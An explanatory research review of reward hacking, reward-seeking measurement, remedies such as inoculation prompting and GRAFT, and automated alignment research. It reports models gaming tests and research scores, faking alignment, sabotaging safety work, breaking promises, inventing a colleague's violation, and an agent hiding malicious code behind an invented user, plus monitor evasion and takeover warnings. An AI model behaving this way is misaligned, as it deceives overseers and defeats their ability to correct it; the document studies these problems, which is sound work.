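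The models learned about three exploits in advance. In one version of the experiment, hints in the prompt described them. In the other, the researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents about the exploits, such as invented news articles and research papers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded any attempt that passed the tests. Finally, the researchers gave the models six evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks.

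Models that had learned to exploit the tests also misbehaved in these evaluations, in ways that earning the coding rewards did not require. They pretended to share their developers' goals, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals of their own.

The models knew about the exploits beforehand, so the study is evidence about what happens after a model starts exploiting its tests, not about how often a model would discover an exploit by itself. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the study exactly, because the company's models and training environments are private.

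### Attempts to reproduce it

Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and tools. Their models consistently learned to exploit the tests but did not consistently become misaligned. The table shows the four runs in which a model learned to exploit the tests after training on synthetic documents, with no hints in the prompt. All four used Olmo models.

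| Run | Misaligned behaviour, average of six evaluations | Misaligned behaviour in the "frame a colleague" evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

In the last column, the model plays a trading assistant. It learns that the firm will expand the assistant's role if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it has a chance to invent a violation. In the first run, this evaluation accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points, and the other five average 2.4%.

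The institute's comparison models were trained the same way, but with the exploits disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker because its comparison model had also become more misaligned. For Olmo 32B and one of OpenAI's open models, training on the synthetic documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. Some of the effect may therefore come from training on documents about reward hacking rather than from reward hacking itself.

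Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so honest solutions failed, and gave it hints about how to exploit the tests. Misalignment rose at about the time the model began to exploit them. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to do so, so reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to have caused the increase.

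But learning to exploit flawed checks does not always lead to wider misalignment. Other researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a wider variety of exploitable coding tasks without first describing the exploits to them. Both models discovered exploits and used some of them on new tasks, yet showed essentially no wider misalignment, including on Anthropic's six evaluations. Both could still become misaligned when researchers trained them directly on bad examples. The studies' results might differ because of the synthetic documents, the variety of exploits, the models or the amount of training, and no experiment has yet separated these causes.

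There is also some evidence that good dispositions can generalize. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rewarded for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved outside the training domains. This supports the general idea behind premise 3, but it doesn't show that the effects of an exploit in a coding task will generalize as widely.

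### Measuring reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

They used a harmless choice between two equivalent styles of Python code, A and B. One copy of a model trained on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards A and users prefer B. Another copy trained on documents in which the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

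grader gap = share using A when the grader rewards A − share using A when the grader rewards B

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. The test has to give the grader and users opposing preferences, because in early tests that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it.

The method mostly gave the right answer for models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

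The researchers then tested four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different stages of training, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities without safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning had therefore not simply made the model more responsive to any authority it had read about.

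Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
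|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluation that visibly rewarded honesty could therefore have made it seem that training had improved the model's character. The documents in the second column did not cause the dishonesty, because the late checkpoint had broken its promise at nearly the same rate before reading any. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar difference.

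Exploiting tests seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained on exploitable coding tasks. On one style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models had learned something more general than the exploits themselves.

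This is good evidence for premise 3 but weaker evidence for premise 4, because every test was a task that a grader could plausibly score. The o3 results also come from a single training run of an older model, and later safety training might have changed them. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the documents had failed.

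Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026) as evidence that reward hacking could lead to autonomous cyberattacks, and that a model can actively get around a model judge instead of merely writing answers that the judge likes.

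### Is the behaviour confined to graded tests?

A competing interpretation of these results is that models learn a set of tricks and a tendency to seek reward when they can see or guess how they will be scored, while their behaviour elsewhere barely changes. The Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b experiment fits this interpretation well. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as dependent on context, so a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

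The results in which models framed a colleague seem to count against it, since inventing a violation isn't a way to pass a unit test. But the scenario is staged, and a model might treat it as a puzzle with a winning move. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one misaligned model it was being evaluated reduced its bad behaviour more than telling it to act well. This could mean that the model gives evaluators what they seem to want, or that it hides its behaviour from them. The effect was small, and they tested only two models.

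The possible explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | The model learned only tricks | The model seeks reward | The model is broadly misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding task with a familiar flaw | Exploits it | Exploits it | Probably exploits it |
| A new kind of graded task with an unfamiliar flaw | Works normally | Looks for what earns reward | May exploit it |
| A chance to harm someone, with no sign of a grader | Works normally | Hard to predict, since there is no reward to aim at | Does harm more often |

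To test the last row, which matters most, researchers could compare a model that had learned to exploit its training tasks with one trained on repaired versions of the same tasks. Both would get the same opportunity to cause harm in settings ranging from a coding test to routine office correspondence. If the rival reading is right, the difference between the models will disappear as the settings look less like tests. A difference that remained in ordinary correspondence would be evidence against that reading, especially after both models had trained on documents saying that nobody grades such work.

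Such an experiment is difficult because a model may still suspect that it is being tested. OpenAI reported that by the end of capabilities training, a model's reasoning about oversight was sometimes so elaborate that researchers couldn't tell whether it thought it was being evaluated. Records of real use would help because they capture situations that no researcher staged.

Even if the rival reading is correct, the behaviour could do a lot of damage, because AI agents do much of their real work in settings that resemble their training, where tests and monitors check what they do.

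### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, warned an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The reasoning he shared with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano added that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

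Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that published malicious code while trying to complete a challenge in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and invented another user to support its request.

This shows that an agent can deceive people outside a test to complete its task, but not which disposition caused the deception. The agent had an assigned challenge, so either reward-seeking or broader misalignment could explain its behaviour. Christiano's forecast also depends on how quickly models become able to take control and whether people can correct them first. The experiments on reward hacking do not measure either of these.

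*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would work for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

### Repairing the checks

The most direct remedy is to remove the weaknesses that models exploit. When Jose and Stastny repaired every known weakness in their coding tasks, training no longer produced the rise in misalignment. This worked because they had built the tasks and knew where the weaknesses were. In a large collection of real tasks, developers are likely to miss some weaknesses.

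Developers can use a monitor to detect exploits during training and penalise them, but the model may then learn exploits that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues give a toy example in which a model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer earns 1 point, and a flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for the word "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detects only "actually". If developers penalise flagged answers, "A banana is indeed yellow" becomes the highest-scoring answer, and the monitor detects no exploit.

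The same thing happened in a number game in which a model had to write both a solution and a test. The monitor caught attempts in which the model replaced the test with a meaningless one. After training with a penalty, the model never did this, but in about 26% of attempts it removed one of the game's rules from the test instead.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed check in place, but during training developers add an instruction telling the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Exploiting a test would otherwise be practice in disobedience. The instruction makes the same behaviour consistent with obedience, so training is less likely to make the model generally disobedient. Developers remove the instruction before they use the model.

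Another explanation is that the instruction leaves training with less to change. If training pushes a model to exploit every test, a model that already exploits 80% of them because of the instruction has to change much less than one that starts at 5%. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions which brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training did more to prevent it afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many instructions without training a model with each one.

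Jose and Stastny report that inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study. It also worked in their own study, where the models still learned to exploit the tests almost every time but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to.

Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. In two of their evaluations, models trained with these prompts showed the highest misalignment. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

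The unwanted behaviour may also persist without showing by default. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt behaved well by default, but an instruction such as "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. For some traits, an effective inoculation prompt is hard to find. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests.

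Jose and Stastny tried to give permission in advance, so that developers wouldn't need to control the later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. The model then endorsed this view, even in debates and when judging its own exploits. But after learning to exploit tests, it was more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

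Documents could create a new association. When they linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to exploit tests also gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. But Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents were too weak to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned from ordinary text. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and far more training on documents might override that link. In their experiments, though, what a model said about reward hacking did not reliably predict how learning to do it would affect the model's behaviour.

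### Confining exploits to removable parameters

GRAFT, which Ward and colleagues introduced in October 2026, lets a model learn exploits in parameters that developers later delete. It works as follows:

1. Developers freeze the original model and add two sets of new parameters, called "retain" and "forget".
2. The model attempts the training tasks with both sets switched on.
3. A monitor looks for exploits. Attempts that it flags update only the forget set, and all other attempts update both sets.
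4. The model also practises with only the retain set switched on, preferably on separate tasks that have no known exploits.
5. After training, developers delete the forget set.

The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding detection. In the number game, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRAFT replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while it had both sets. After the researchers deleted the forget set, exploits of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the game that the model could not exploit, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Directing the updates was essential, because when every attempt updated both sets, deleting one still left exploits in about 22% of attempts.

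The monitor could detect only one kind of exploit, but the others never became common, probably because the detectable exploit already earned full reward and the model had little to gain from finding another. This can't explain the results in some toy tasks, where the model kept using undetectable exploits during training and deleting the forget set still removed most of them.

Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at command-line tasks, half of which were exploits. A simulated monitor labelled only a fifth of the exploits. When prompted to cheat, the trained model did so on none of 99 new tasks, while a model trained only on the honest attempts cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods had low cheating rates, so the experiment couldn't show that GRAFT was better in ordinary use.

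GRAFT can remove useful skills along with exploits, because unflagged attempts update both sets. It can also fail if the model stops making honest attempts, since training then has none to reinforce. The researchers used simple programs as monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments and chose their blind spots, so a model judge might behave differently. Ward and colleagues measured exploitation and task performance but not wider misalignment, so they did not test whether deleting the forget set would also stop a model from framing a colleague.

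## Checkable and uncheckable parts of alignment research

Designing a method like GRAFT is alignment research, and AI systems now do some of this work. A program can grade part of the work, such as whether a training method reduces exploits in a number game. Deciding which method is worth trying takes judgment, and so does deciding whether a method that works on a small model would keep a far more capable model from harming people.

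### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong training. In this kind of training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed labels. The researchers chose this problem because a program can grade the result. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the strong model did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. The models had to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. In OpenAI's 2023 experiments on this kind of task, the strong models barely outperformed their weak supervisors.

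Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each starting from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. They shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

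The comparison gives the agents an advantage. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so some of their 0.97 may come from picking submissions that happened to suit the test data.

To check this, the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding data, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code. This method relied on what the strong model could already do without training, which was much less for code.

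One method had scored 0.78 on the small models. Wen and colleagues also tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect their way of asking Sonnet for its preferences was too simple. This single attempt is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail on large models, but it provides no evidence that they work there.

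The agents also gamed the score. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose or fell.

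None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Some shortcuts passed tests on data from a different source. PGR is simple arithmetic, but people who knew the purpose of the experiment had to recognise that these high scores were false passes and disqualify them.

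### Ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten problems with public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small open model. A separate evaluator scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks:

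share of the gap closed = (score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 53%. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

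The best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all the tests with Petri, a tool in which one model stages conversations meant to draw out another's misbehaviour. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

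For comparison, 28 safety researchers with relevant publications had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents 85%, yet the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

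A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The monitor read the agents' reasoning, so it might miss cheating by a model that left its plans out of that reasoning.

The scoring was also only partly mechanical. Some benchmarks compare answers by rule, but in others a model grades free text. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version says that evaluations specified in advance decided this. The later wording is more accurate because people fixed the criteria beforehand, but a model still used discretion in applying some of them.

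In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether any of the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

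### Judging research proposals

The agents in these studies didn't have to decide which problems were worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of that skill by asking models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. One proposal was to find out whether a model can evade its monitors more easily if it can observe details such as their response times.

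Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Four of ten recruited researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been in that discussion.

| Stage | All judgments | Judgments made with strong confidence |
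|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

The researchers' first judgments agreed only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Neither discussion alone nor confidence alone clearly helped. In the transcripts, the most common causes of disagreement were different expectations about how well a technique would work (23%) and different views of what makes a proposal valuable (21%). In another 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading fairly easily, but it may not resolve disagreement about what a future experiment will find.

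Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence judgments made after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

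The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the recorded preference on 60% of pairs. Almost all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. With the question hidden, their accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

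This bias may be easy to correct, so the gap between models and people could close quickly. But because of the filtering, TASTE covers only pairs where one proposal seemed clearly better. Like much of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, it also measures agreement with raters, and its labels don't show how the projects turned out.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in a larger test, which covered machine learning in general rather than safety. Twelve models judged whether the designs in 1,099 proposals were sound. The proposals were taken from conference submissions with the results removed, and the labels came from the conference reviewers. With ordinary instructions, the models accepted 74% of the unsound proposals and 92% of the sound ones. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they accepted 20% of the unsound proposals and 36% of the sound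 ones.

*J*, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, was about 0.18 with the ordinary instructions and 0.16 with the strict ones. The stricter instructions replaced false passes with false fails and left the models no better at telling good designs from bad. These models are older than the best ones in TASTE, and the reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results. The models still accepted 65% of the unsound proposals in a set of 327 that experts judged without seeing results.

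### When the decisive test is unsafe

Better judges would not remove every obstacle. Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that some alignment work is hard to check because the most informative test is dangerous. (Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, whatever they use their abilities for.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

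1. It is easier to automate research when an AI system can try something, observe the outcome and adjust.
2. Feedback often has to trade directness for safety. Giving patients a new drug shows directly whether it works, but it may kill them. Testing it in a dish is safe but less informative.
3. Capabilities research has feedback that is both fairly direct and fairly safe. A bad idea eventually shows up as a poor benchmark score or a lost profit, and the developers can try again.
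4. The decisive outcome in alignment is how a superintelligent system behaves when it could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can deploy a misaligned one, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training.
5. Safer substitutes, such as whether research looks good to human evaluators, may not track that outcome.
6. So alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research, and could fall behind even if the alignment problem is solvable.

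Griffin presents this as a possibility and says that little of it is new. The third premise implies only that developers can safely find out whether a system has become more capable, not that more capable AI is safe.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, to which Griffin contributed, adds that later experiments normally expose bad judgments in science, which lets scientists correct them. For decades, physicists believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

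The argument's scope depends on how much alignment research lacks safe tests. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) points out that much of this research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. In the discussion of the essay, Carlsmith gives the example of relativity, a huge conceptual advance that people could still check through its predictions and mathematics. Research closer to philosophy or forecasting is harder to evaluate, because neither experiments nor proofs help much. Carlsmith also thinks it "very possible" that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

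### Gradual progress, proxies and further problems

If AI improves gradually, developers may not need one decisive test. They could deploy a slightly more capable model, see what goes wrong while the harm is limited, and fix it before building the next one. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, who now works at Anthropic, expects a fairly continuous transition to automated alignment researchers. He reports that simple additions to training reduced one kind of misbehaviour by AI agents to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

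Gradual progress helps only if failures remain visible. Developers can still read most of what models write, and misaligned models often reveal their intentions in their reasoning. But the first model able to hide its intentions might look like just another incremental improvement. Leike also warns that capabilities could improve much faster once AI does more of the research, which would leave less time to learn from each generation. Griffin accepts that the argument depends partly on how continuous progress will be.

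Another objection is that proxies may be good enough. Leike argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model they can trust to do alignment research as well as they do, and experts can still understand work at that level. In the August study, optimising several benchmarks also improved results on tests the agents hadn't seen, which supports the use of proxies for known failures in small models.

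Honesty tests are proxies for honesty. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model could still predict their results accurately, so its success wouldn't reveal the problem.

Combining many proxies helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is misaligned, and each of ten studies would miss the misalignment half the time but never raise a false alarm. If the studies' errors are independent and all ten find nothing, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption and so miss the same cases, it falls only to 33%. Agents built on the same model are especially likely to share assumptions.

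A commenter on Griffin's note objected that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. This is true, so some of the difficulty would exist without automation. The institute's paper argues that AI errors may still be harder to catch, because training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Models may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Reviewers who know this can trust AI-written research less, but then automation saves them less work.

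The most ambitious reply to Griffin is that solving one gradable problem could help solve others. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in every field, developers could use it to train models on people's imperfect judgments of research plans, and the models could learn to judge plans better than the judgments they were trained on. Wen and colleagues chose their problem partly for this reason.

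This would require the method to work on a task very different from those on which agents developed it, and the best method's score already fell by half from chat data to code. The labels would also be much worse. The researchers' first judgments in TASTE agreed barely more often than chance, and any bias they shared might survive the training.

Developers could try a limited version now by training a model on the scores researchers gave before discussion and testing it on TASTE pairs from questions left out of training. Baig and colleagues propose using the benchmark to test training methods this way. With only 92 pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test could detect only a large improvement.
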